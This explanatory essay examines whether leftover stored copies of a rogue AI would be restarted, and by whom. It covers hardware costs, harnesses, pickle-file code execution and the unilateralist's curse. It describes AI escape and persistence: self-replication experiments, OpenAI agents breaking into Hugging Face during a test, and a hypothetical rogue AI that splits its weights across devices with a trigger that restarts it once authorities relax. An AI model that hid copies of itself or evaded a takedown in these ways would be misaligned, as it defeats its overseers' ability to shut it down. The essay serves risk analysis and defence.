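# Who would restart stored copies of a rogue AI, and how much danger the copies pose until someone does

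## What a stored model is and what it takes to start one

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of anyone else with the authority to run it. If one appeared, governments, AI companies and cloud providers would probably attempt a takedown, shutting down every running instance and deleting every stored copy they could find. Deletion is less certain to succeed than shutdown because an AI model is stored as a file, and files end up in backups, on forgotten servers and on file-sharing networks. People disagree over how much these leftover copies matter. Some hold that a file does nothing by itself and that the danger lies with whoever runs it, while others expect that some person or machine will eventually run it. No one is known to have restarted a rogue AI, so both sides have to infer from similar cases, mostly from what people do with ordinary models.

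Suppose the authorities switch off every server running a rogue AI, the cloud companies close its accounts, and investigators wipe every copy they know of. They miss a complete copy of the model on an external drive, which a technician at a small hosting firm had used some weeks earlier to back up a customer's disk. The drive now lies in a drawer. The running population, meaning the number of instances active at a given time, is zero, and it will stay zero while the drive is in the drawer. To start even one instance, somebody or something has to supply a good deal that is not on the drive.

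### From a file to a working agent

The drive holds the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training and arranged in large tables. To produce text, a computer turns the input into numbers and multiplies them through those tables in a fixed order. The result is a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The computer picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats the process. The stored file only supplies the weights, so a computer has to do all of this calculation. GLM-5.2, for example, is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, meaning that Z.ai has published the weights for anyone to download. Each token passes through 78 layers of tables, according to *GLM-5.2*, a reference page by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Roughly 40 billion weights are used for each token. At two arithmetic operations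 per weight, a common rule of thumb, each token takes about 80 billion operations.

Running a stored model therefore first requires inference software, the program that carries out the multiplications in the right order. One widely used program is vLLM. *GLM-5.2*, vLLM's setup guide for the model of that name, lists, for example, a minimum version of the program and different settings for different makes of chip. The software needs processors, enough fast memory to hold the weights, and electricity.

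A model started this way writes an answer to its prompt and stops. It can write a plan to rent a server, but to act on the plan or do anything else it needs a harness, the program that feeds it prompts, carries out its actions and keeps its notes. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) call this program the agent scaffolding and distinguish sharply between a lone language model and an AI system built around one. Their system runs in a loop. The model receives a goal and the latest observation, then writes down how it understands the situation, what is still lacking, what it plans and what it wants to do next. The scaffolding turns that next step into a command, runs it on the computer and returns the output to the model as the next observation. Typical tools are the command line and the web browser.

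Pan and colleagues studied whether AI systems could copy themselves, and their test for success also suits stored copies. They counted a replica only if it was running and responding to requests, which required four milestones: getting access to a machine, transferring the files, installing and starting the model, and starting the agent program. The copy on the drive in the drawer has completed only the file transfer. The experiments mostly used models with downloadable weights, because an agent that reaches a closed model over the internet can copy its own program but not the weights, and all the copies stop working when the company turns off the server.

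Finally, someone has to supply the machine, by paying for it, owning it or taking it. A restart here means loading a stored copy on hardware and letting it act, with tools and some continuity. Loading the file, typing a few test prompts and closing the window does not count. The restarter is the person, automatic process or other AI that causes the restart.

### Bare copies, triggers and running AIs

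Arguments about leftover copies often go wrong because "a copy survives" can describe very different situations. A model stored on a drive in a drawer is a bare copy, meaning that no program refers to it. Unless an outsider intervenes, it will stay there until the drive's magnetic coating decays.

Before the takedown, a rogue AI could leave a small program on another computer that starts a stored copy when a certain condition holds. Such a program is called a trigger. The stored copy is still a passive file, but the trigger has to run the whole time, on a computer that draws power and that somebody pays for. Investigators can find the trigger and switch it off, and it also stops if the computer's owner cancels the contract or reinstalls the system. However, a program that only waits needs very little computing, so it would stand out much less than a server running a large model.

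A trigger also has to find suitable hardware when it fires. The price table in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as "Sold Out" for February to April 2026 under on-demand rental, the usual way to rent one by the hour. Software requirements also change over time. A person who ran into either problem would look for another supplier or another version, while a simple script would fail, or keep retrying and failing. This is an inference from how automatic programs generally behave, since nobody has documented a trigger attached to a rogue AI's weights.

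An AI that is still running could also restart the copy if it has the copy's location in its notes. It might be an instance that the takedown missed or a different AI system, and either can adapt. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes Anthropic's experiments of October 2026, in which one large model set up a smaller one on other machines in a simplified test. But if the running AI is a surviving instance of the rogue one, the takedown has not succeeded, and the stored copy is a backup for an AI that is already at large. Much of the alarm about dormant copies seems to come from this case, though a running population's ability to restore itself from backups doesn't show that the backups could restore the population by themselves.

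### Files that carry code

Some weight files, however, contain more than numbers. The most familiar example is the pickle file, the default format for weights in the PyTorch programming library. *Pickle Scanning*, a help page from Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models, explains that a pickle file stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. The loading program carries out these instructions as it reads them, and an instruction may call other code on the machine, so whoever prepared the file can make a command run on the computer of whoever loads it. Hugging Face suggests a plainer format called safetensors as one way to avoid the problem, but *PickleBall* (2025) reports that 44.9% of popular models on the site still use pickle.

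Other formats have had the same problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that a specially prepared model for Keras, another programming library, could run code despite a safe mode meant to prevent it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes a more ordinary route. Some models need custom code to work, which is stored in the same repository as the weights and runs with the user's privileges once the user agrees to trust it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that an automatic scanner had let through.

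In all of these mechanisms, the code in the file runs only when somebody loads the model. The file can be inspected without running the code, as the Hugging Face page shows by using a tool that lists the instructions in a pickle without executing them. Backup programs and file-sharing clients also copy the file without running the code. Once the code does run, it is a conventional program, limited by the computer it runs on. If that computer is an office laptop, the code can't give it enough memory for a model with 744 billion parameters.

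With such files, a careless person who only means to ask an unknown model a few questions may also launch a program they have never looked at. Better loading software reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. The tool that *PickleBall* introduces rejected all the malicious files in its test set and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. A user in a hurry might be tempted to load the remaining harmless files, about one in five, some other way.

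### Memory, machines and rent

How large a machine a restart needs follows, to a first approximation, from one multiplication:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is a single weight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16-bit precision, which takes two bytes per weight. Rounding them to 8 bits halves their size and rounding to 4 bits halves it again, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. Running the model takes more memory than the weights alone, because it also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

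A small model of 9 billion parameters takes up 9 billion × 2 bytes, or 18 gigabytes (GB). It fits on one 24 GB graphics card, a size people buy for gaming, and leaves 6 GB to work with. On 3 December 2026 the price aggregator *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed single cards of this size at about $0.16 to $0.27 an hour. Renting one nonstop for thirty days would cost between $115 and $194, and a restarter who already owns such a card pays only for electricity.

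GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to its developer, which take up 1,488 GB at two bytes each. Tom's Hardware gives the size as over 1 terabyte, and SemiAnalysis quotes a count of the published file that comes to 753 billion parameters, about 1% more. In normal operation, all the weights have to be within immediate reach, even though the model uses only about 40 billion of them for any one token. This is because most layers select 8 of 256 blocks of weights for each token, and the next token may need a different 8. vLLM lists a minimum of 1,786 GB of memory for the 16-bit version, a fifth more than the weights alone, spread over several servers.

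Most people would use the 8-bit version, which the same guide treats as the practical default. It takes up 744 GB and fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200s, data-centre chips with 141 GB of memory each (1,128 GB in total). This equipment is specialised but not unusual. *GLM-5.2-FP8*, a catalogue page for Dell's customers, lists three configurations of standard Dell servers that can run this version.

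Peterson (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 Price Comparison (November 2026)*, found that renting one chip costs from $3.85 to $10.85 an hour at twelve providers. Peterson writes for a company that rents out chips, but one of the mid-range figures can be checked against CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing*, which lists the eight-chip server at $50.44 an hour, or about $6.31 per chip. Multiplying Peterson's lowest and highest rates by the number of chips gives the following costs for GLM-5.2, shown next to those of the small model.

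| Model and precision | Weights alone | Machine | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, 16-bit | 18 GB | one 24 GB graphics card | $0.16–0.27 | $115–194 |
| GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 372 GB | four H200s | $15–43 | $11,000–31,000 |
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | 744 GB | one server with eight H200s | $31–87 | $22,000–62,000 |
| GLM-5.2, 16-bit | 1,488 GB | two such servers | $62–174 | $44,000–125,000 |

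The 4-bit row is somewhat idealised. One 4-bit version that vLLM's guide covers is about 465 GB, because parts of the model stay at higher precision, and it needs chips from a newer generation than the H200.

Someone could also buy the hardware. Peterson prices an eight-chip system at $293,000 in one passage and at $350,000 to $450,000 in another, roughly the price of a house. The system draws 10.2 kilowatts, about as much as seven electric space heaters. At Peterson's assumed rate of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.33 an hour, far less than the rent. For someone who already controls such a machine, at a university or a company, a restart would therefore mainly mean giving up other uses of it.

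These prices have been rising. The H200 cost 160% more to rent in October 2026 than in January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In the last week of November its rental price rose another 14.7%, to $6.88 an hour, by the estimate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). List prices have been steadier, and Peterson's average rose only 2% between August and November. It is also uncertain how well GLM-5.2 represents a rogue AI. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, and a model that escaped from one of them might need considerably more than eight chips.

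Storage costs very little by comparison. The full 16-bit file fits on a 2-terabyte drive from an electronics shop. Copies of a model this size can therefore be plentiful even though the machines able to run it are scarce.

### What comes back and what does not

Restarting a stored model brings back whatever is in its weights. This includes its skills, its knowledge of the world up to the end of its training, and its dispositions, which are the tendencies to act in certain ways that it learned in training. If those dispositions made the AI go rogue, they return each time anyone runs a copy.

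But an AI system might also go wrong because of something outside its weights, such as an instruction in its harness, a goal a user gave it, or a plan it worked out over weeks and wrote down in its notes. In that case, restarting the weights alone would bring back a model with the same abilities but possibly none of the plan. A real case would probably involve both the weights and something outside them, and it might be hard to tell from the outside which had caused the damage. If the rogue AI trained itself further while it was at large, a backup made before that training would contain the earlier version.

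Anything the system kept outside the weights is lost unless somebody saved it separately. A copy restarted from the weights alone would have no record of its earlier run or of the takedown, and it would not have the current date until the harness supplied it. It would have no accounts, passwords or money, and no contact with anyone who had helped it before.

Saving notes is easy, however, because they take up little space. A million words of English come to about 6 megabytes, a few millionths of the size of GLM-5.2, so any drive with room for the weights has room for the notes. Passwords can be stored in the same folder, but they may no longer work, because a provider can close the account. A bank can likewise freeze a balance. Cryptocurrency is different because anyone with the key can spend the coins, provided that nobody has moved them in the meantime. A stored copy may therefore come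 with anything from no notes or credentials to a fairly complete set, and a takedown that also closes accounts and seizes funds makes most of that material worthless.

### The chain of conditions

Several things have to happen in sequence before a bare copy becomes a running rogue AI. The copy has to survive, which means that nobody reuses the drive and the drive does not fail. Somebody then has to find the copy and recognize what it is, or at least want it, perhaps only as a capable model that is free to download. They need hardware that can hold it. They have to run it with a harness and tools, although a chat window would satisfy most people's curiosity. They also have to keep it running after it first crashes and the first bill arrives.

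The probability that one copy gets all the way is the product of the separate probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

P(restart) = P(survives) × P(found) × P(wanted) × P(gets hardware) × P(run with tools) × P(kept going)

The result is sensitive to the odds of each step, as two invented examples show. If each of the six steps has a 50% chance, the product is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, but if each has a 90% chance, it is 53%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a rogue AI, and they surely differ between copies. They also tend to be correlated. Someone who finds the weights by searching for them already wants to run them, and has quite likely thought about hardware. Many copies in many places give more chances for all six steps to happen, so an estimate of restarts per year has to include the number of copies as well as the odds for each.

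RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides what an AI would have to do to replicate on its own into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting there for long periods. For a stored copy, the weights are already out. The restarter has to supply the resources and hardware, because the copy can do nothing before it runs. The copy can help only with persisting, for instance by earning money.

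Almost anyone could afford the hardware to run a 9-billion-parameter copy, but a model that small is much less capable than a large one, and there are many free alternatives to it. A copy on the scale of GLM-5.2 would be more serious once it ran, but the last condition would then depend on someone paying for it. At Peterson's rates, a restarter without their own machine would have spent between $22,000 and $62,000 by the end of the first month, and would have to keep paying to run it any longer.

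## The view that the danger lies with whoever runs the copy

The main reason for thinking that leftover copies of a rogue AI matter little is that anyone able to run one could run a published model of similar ability instead. A stored copy takes no action, so it can do harm only through an operator, the person or organisation that runs a model and supplies its machine and tools. An operator who wants to do harm and can pay the $22,000 or more a month needed to run a rogue AI the size of GLM-5.2 could run GLM-5.2 itself for the same money, since Z.ai lets anyone download it. Deleting the last few copies would therefore remove very little danger, and the effort would do more good if it went into deterring operators, watching who rents large machines, and protecting the systems operators might attack.

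The writers whose work best supports this view were discussing published models, misuse, and AI agents that were already running. None of them discusses a rogue AI's weights in storage, and some might reject extending their arguments to that case.

### Who is responsible for an agent

The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the companies that build and run AI agents for the damage the agents do. He wrote *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026) in response to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. He argues that what people call rogue AI is a harness, a fairly simple program, running in a loop around a language model. He compares a long run of the loop to a game of telephone in which the program acts on every garbled message, so it will almost certainly stray from what its operator intended. He wants regulators to impose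 stringent liability on the companies.

A copy on a drive has no such loop until someone sets one up. On Newport's reasoning, that person would be as responsible for the results as if they had used any other model. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on OpenAI in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may give the company an excuse. By extension, someone who restarted a rogue AI could not defend themselves by pointing out that it was rogue.

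Newport's description of the agents is open to dispute, though. In an update of 1 September, he acknowledged that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops, whereas his first account had implied a few loops with helpers. Commenters objected that the agents had pursued their aims intelligently and persistently, which doesn't fit a game of telephone very well. One added that describing agents as having goals yields testable predictions.

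None of this undermines Newport's view of liability, but who is liable for a copy is a separate question from how dangerous it is. A dog's owner may be liable for its bites, but how likely it is to bite depends partly on the dog. In the same way, what a restarted copy does will depend partly on the dispositions in its weights, whoever is to blame. Liability reduces the danger only if people who might restart a copy know what they are starting and expect the police to find them.

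### What a stored copy adds

The claim that an operator could just as well use a published model is about marginal risk, the danger something adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk in open-weight models. In one of its examples, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, so the model's answers alone don't show that it has made anyone less safe.

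For a stored copy, the first step of the method is to name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "A criminal group rents an eight-chip server and uses the copy to break into company networks" is specific enough to assess, while "a rogue AI comes back" is too vague. The specific version also excludes most individuals, because they could not afford the server.

The next two steps are to work out how much danger would exist without the copy and what defences exist against it. The criminal group could already use a published model or conventional hacking software, some of which is free and has existed for years. Companies protect their networks in layers, so a single flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders to report flaws. A rogue copy would probably meet some extra resistance, because file hosts could remove it wherever they recognised it.

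The fourth step is to compare the danger with and without the copy. No one is known to have restarted a copy, so the comparison has to rest on the copy's ability. If it is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, the group gains almost nothing from it.

However, Kapoor and colleagues also allow other baselines, such as a closed model that people can use only through its developer's servers. This matters if the rogue AI came from a company that still sells access to the same model. The company can block a customer it catches using the model to break into networks, but it can't block someone who runs the stored copy on their own machine. The copy would then let people use the model without the company's supervision. How much danger that adds depends on how good the supervision is, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

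Fifth, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond to the new danger. Kapoor and colleagues discuss fake sexual images of real people, some of which come from image models that run on a phone or a laptop. They treat stopping the spread of such models as generally infeasible, but they support a crackdown on versions specially adapted to make these images. A rogue copy seems more like the adapted versions, because few people have a legitimate use for it and the public would lose almost nothing if it were removed. So even on this view, a takedown should include deleting the copies that are easy to find, and the argument only counts against spending heavily on the last few.

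An analyst assessing a stored copy has to state the assumptions, and the two that matter most are that published models are about as capable as the copy and that the operator decides what the copy does.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two cases and found that open-weight models added little danger when used to search automatically for software flaws, but considerable danger when used to make fake sexual images. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since then, so it is weak evidence about a rogue AI today. Kapoor and colleagues also judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete, but stressed that this did not make them wrong. Similarly, a lack of evidence that stored copies pose a large marginal risk should not be taken as evidence that the risk is small.

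A more serious limit is that the method covers only intentional misuse. In a footnote, the paper sets aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and it makes no allowance for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A rogue AI is close to the case it leaves out. To see how much this matters, one can write the marginal risk for a group of similar operators as a product:

marginal risk = number who run the copy × (chance of serious harm with the copy − chance of serious harm with whatever they would otherwise run)

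Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 criminals run the copy. Each would have had a 5% chance of causing serious harm with a published model, and the copy raises this to 6%, so the expected number of additional incidents is 20 × 1%, or 0.2. Now suppose that 200 curious people also run it with tools. They would have caused no serious harm with an ordinary model, but each person's copy has a 1% chance of causing some by itself. That adds 200 × 1%, or 2 expected incidents, ten times as many as the criminals add. The argument that operators could use a published model instead therefore works well for people who already mean harm, but is much less reassuring about people who don't.

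### Protecting the targets instead

If a published model would serve attackers equally well, it makes sense to spend money on protecting their targets. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue for this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control. One of their examples is phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or other private information. Teaching models to refuse is unreliable because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Only the attacker's own program contains the rest of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in defenses downstream of the model, such as email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training.

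None of these defences depends on which model wrote the email, so they should work about as well against a restarted copy that does the same thing. The essay mentions related cases only briefly. It lists the theft of a closed model's weights among the shocks society should prepare for, and it mentions an AI agent that "escapes" and makes copies of itself. Narayanan and Kapoor class the escape as misalignment, meaning the AI acts against the intent of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they also place the main defence against it downstream.

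Hunting for the last copies could also do harm in itself. In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against measures that act on harm that is only anticipated, restrict people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government. Asking a website to take down a file would hardly count as such a measure. Searching private drives and company backups would restrict many people who had done nothing wrong, to prevent harm that might never happen. The gain might not last either, since by their estimate open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most.

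Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly protected, and that the US government has a weak record of investing in defences. Money saved on deletion would not automatically be spent on them. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped write the marginal-risk paper, so it is not independent support for their essays.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* states their position more generally, comparing making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model and have to be judged case by case. Deleting weights is a model-level measure, and its effect depends on what the weights contain.

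### When the copy itself matters

If the rogue AI was an unreleased model well ahead of anything that people can download, an operator would have no equal substitute for the copy, and the calculation that gave a small number for a copy like GLM-5.2 could give a large one. Downstream defences might also fall short. Kapoor and colleagues assumed in their low estimate for software flaws that defenders would keep better access to the best tools for finding them, but an operator with the copy might have the better tool. But the company that built the model could let defenders use it. The stored weights also stay the same while published models improve, so a copy found years later would probably have lost most of its advantage.

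The case also weakens if the copy has goals that its operator would not have chosen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety researcher concludes that AI is not sentient but "neither is it simply a tool of its wielder". This evidence comes from running agents, in a test their operator had set up with reduced safeguards, so Newport can fairly cite it for his view too. But it shows that an operator's intentions do not reliably predict what a model will do.

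Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a system that misinterprets instructions fails at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. That may well be true of a company that adopts software step by step, but someone restarting a copy alone might give it full access immediately. A rogue AI has also presumably already got past some of its developer's tests.

A copy with its own goals would also be a poor tool. A fraudster who needs ten thousand emails would probably go back to a published model after the copy had strayed from the task a few times. Unwanted goals may therefore reduce the number of people who keep a copy running but increase the danger from each person who does.

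Operators may also misjudge what they are running. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that roughly nine weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning sign and the final shutdown. They treat the delay as a failure of management, which supports holding operators to account. The delay is also discouraging, because OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff who knew the models, and a hobbyist would have neither. In the Harvard Gazette interview *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens said that even experts find these models very difficult to understand. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026), thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. A person who loads a rogue copy, believing it to be an ordinary free model, could go from delegating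 to losing control without noticing.

The owner of the hardware may not have agreed to run anything. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack that installed an AI agent with full system access on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. The person who launched the attack was still responsible, but the owners had made no decision that a threat of liability could have changed.

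## The view that someone or something will start it

People who hold the opposing view agree that a stored copy does nothing by itself, but they think someone or something will probably start it. Some expect copies to end up with many people who don't know each other, and think that sooner or later one of them will run a copy. Others expect an automatic process or another AI to start it, so they think stored copies matter mainly as backups for AIs that are still running.

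People often argue both that a person will restart the AI and that a machine will. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, worries about AI that can copy itself to new machines, pay for them and adapt to attempts to stop it. Segerie argues that if such a model leaked, file-sharing networks would keep it available permanently. Rebooting every cloud provider would not be enough, because individuals could download the model and launch it again, or the agent could hibernate on local computers. The first possibility relies on people to restart the model and the second on machines, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

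### One holder out of many

A model on a file-sharing network may reach hundreds of people who have never met. Even if nearly all of them think running it would be a terrible idea, one person who disagrees can start it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines this kind of situation in general, without discussing AI weights. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone. They all want what is best for the world, but they judge the action's value imperfectly. The action happens if the most optimistic person approves of it, however many others are against it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

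One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The winner's curse in auctions is a similar effect. Armstrong points out in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016) that the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else at the auction thought the item was worth less.

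The mathematics is short. Suppose that N people hold a copy and that running it would have a true value to the world of V, which is negative. Each person's estimate of V is off by a random amount, and each runs the copy only if their own estimate comes out above zero. If p is the chance that one person makes an error that large, then

P(at least one person runs it) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a bell curve and measure V in units of a typical error (one standard deviation). When V is −1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action good. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The same formula gives the following results for larger groups and worse actions.

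| People able to act | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 50% | 8.8% | 0.54% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |

In this model, holders are unselfish and have no general bias towards optimism. A holder might run the copy to find out what had gone wrong with it, or because they believed that the authorities had shut down a harmless system. Such holders are interested in this particular AI, so the argument that operators could just as well run GLM-5.2, a published model of equal ability, doesn't apply to them. Selfish holders would add to the risk, since they could run the copy even if they correctly judged that doing so was bad for the world.

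### How well the curse fits stored copies

The right-hand column of the table is less alarming than the left because even 100 people will probably all refrain if a restart looks obviously disastrous. The rows count only people who know what they have and can run it. If 1,000 people hold the file but only 20 can pay for an eight-chip server, the row for 20 applies.

The model also assumes that people make their errors independently. After a well-publicised takedown, the holders would all have read much the same news about the AI, so their estimates would tend to be wrong in the same direction. If they all made the same error, 1,000 holders would be no more likely to restart the AI than one. But shared errors could also make a restart more likely, for instance if a popular account claimed that the AI had been harmless.

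The paper's model assumes that acting takes no resources, which is nearly true of some of its examples. A scientist can reveal a dangerous discovery with one remark at a conference, and nobody can take it back. Someone who restarts a large AI model, by contrast, has to pay for every hour it runs and can change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues think a milder form of the unilateralist's curse persists when an action is reversible, because undoing it takes resources and the harm may come before anyone notices the problem.

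The curse seems to fit the deletion of copies better than it fits restarts. It also works in reverse, because one person can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. If the authorities asked 1,000 holders to delete their copies and each had a 99% chance of complying, an average of ten copies would remain, and the chance that none would is roughly 1 in 23,000. The authorities might not even find out whether they had succeeded. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that if weights had reached only a limited group, authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had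 made another copy.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such a situation should act alone less readily than their own judgment suggests, for example by requiring a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In their worked example, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. But this requires a rough idea of how many others could act, which someone with a copy of a rogue AI is unlikely to know. Talking it over with other holders would mean admitting to having a copy. Deferring to the law is more practical, although they point out that national laws can recreate the problem among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

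The original paper also concedes that history may not support its advice, since lone dissenters started much of what people now regard as progress. A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Its objection is about whether people should act alone, but the more pressing question for stored copies is whether somebody will restart them, and the two papers have little to disagree about on that question.

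Some people add that the AI itself could persuade a curious hobbyist to run it again. A stored copy can't persuade anyone, so the AI would have to do this before the takedown or leave a message behind. The hobbyist would then have weeks to reconsider without hearing from it, and would also need a suitable machine. People who make this argument often compare AI to computer viruses, which have survived many attempts to eradicate them. But a typical virus takes up a few megabytes at most, while the full version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 400 gigabytes. Still, a determined person could get the hardware. *The Closing Window* considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of chips that no authority monitors.

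### Copies as backups for running AIs

In the machine form of this view, the AI can return without anyone choosing to restart it. Gruetzemacher (2026) gives the most detailed version in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which divides the response to an out-of-control AI into two steps. The first, containment, takes away what the AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electrical power. Containment can succeed even if the AI survives, as long as it can no longer act freely. The second, threat neutralization, removes the AI itself. Gruetzemacher insists on completing this step before anyone lifts the containment measures, because otherwise the threat could return at almost its original size.

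Gruetzemacher gives two reasons to expect a rogue AI to return. First, an AI that anticipates the response could prepare for it. In his example, it splits its weights across many consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI on those devices when the authorities appear to be relaxing their measures. The restarted AI would also have learned from its failed attempt. Second, even without such preparation, he expects that disabled rogue agents will probably start again by default once containment ends. He doesn't explain how, but many servers launch their usual programs when they boot, so restoring power to a data centre could be enough.

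The news-reading program is a trigger and has the usual weaknesses of triggers. Gruetzemacher admits that getting access to so many devices would take long-term planning and strong hacking or persuasion skills, and that the restarted AI might be extremely slow.

An experiment by Anthropic gives an idea of how slow this would be. According to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, the researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. At the same number of parameters per box, GLM-5.2 would need about 430 boxes. All of them would have to be working when the trigger fired. If each had a 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 1.3%. The AI could store several copies of each part, but investigators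 would then have more devices to find. The default restart in a data centre seems more plausible, because the weights there are in one piece and the chips are fast.

Vermeer (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about surviving copies by examining the most drastic measures available. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, he imagines an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity, and considers three options that the United States might be able to carry out on its own.

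The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations, and he doubts that the damage would be reliable, since ordinary buildings provide some shielding. If the AI could then restore itself from backups, the attack would be extremely counterproductive, because people would have crippled the computers and power grids they needed to fight it.

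Shutting down the internet would be less violent but would also leave copies behind. Vermeer says that each method of doing so could at best contain the AI. People would have to eradicate it by other means, and coordinate this without the internet.

His third option is to use other AI systems, including a "hunter/killer" AI that spreads through infected computers and removes the rogue one. Such a system could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But to compete, it might need as much independence as its target, and then people might lose control of it too. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter/killer AI would be more useful for neutralization than for containment. It could only search computers it could reach, so it would never find a copy on an unplugged drive in a drawer.

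The agreement between Vermeer and Gruetzemacher should not count as two independent findings, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and cites it extensively in his own. Neither ran an experiment. Vermeer considers only an AI that has spread around the world or is likely to. Gruetzemacher's framework includes weaker and less widespread systems, but his example of dormant copies concerns an AI that could hide its weights on many connected devices, not a few copies left on offline drives.

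### What each form would have the authorities do

The two forms of this view imply different work after a takedown. If the human form is right, the people to worry about with the drive in the drawer are the technician who made the backup and anyone who might buy or inherit the drive. The authorities would ask hosting firms to check their old backups, prosecute people who knowingly run a copy, and watch for unusual rentals of large machines. They would have to continue for as long as usable copies existed and people were interested in them.

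If only a running AI system would restart the copies, a copy on an unplugged drive is harmless, because no such system can plug it in. A copy in an online backup is dangerous if a surviving instance still has the password. The decisive step is therefore to shut down every running instance and switch off any triggers that could start a copy. Deleting the stored copies can wait until then, because any instance still running could make more from the weights it is using.

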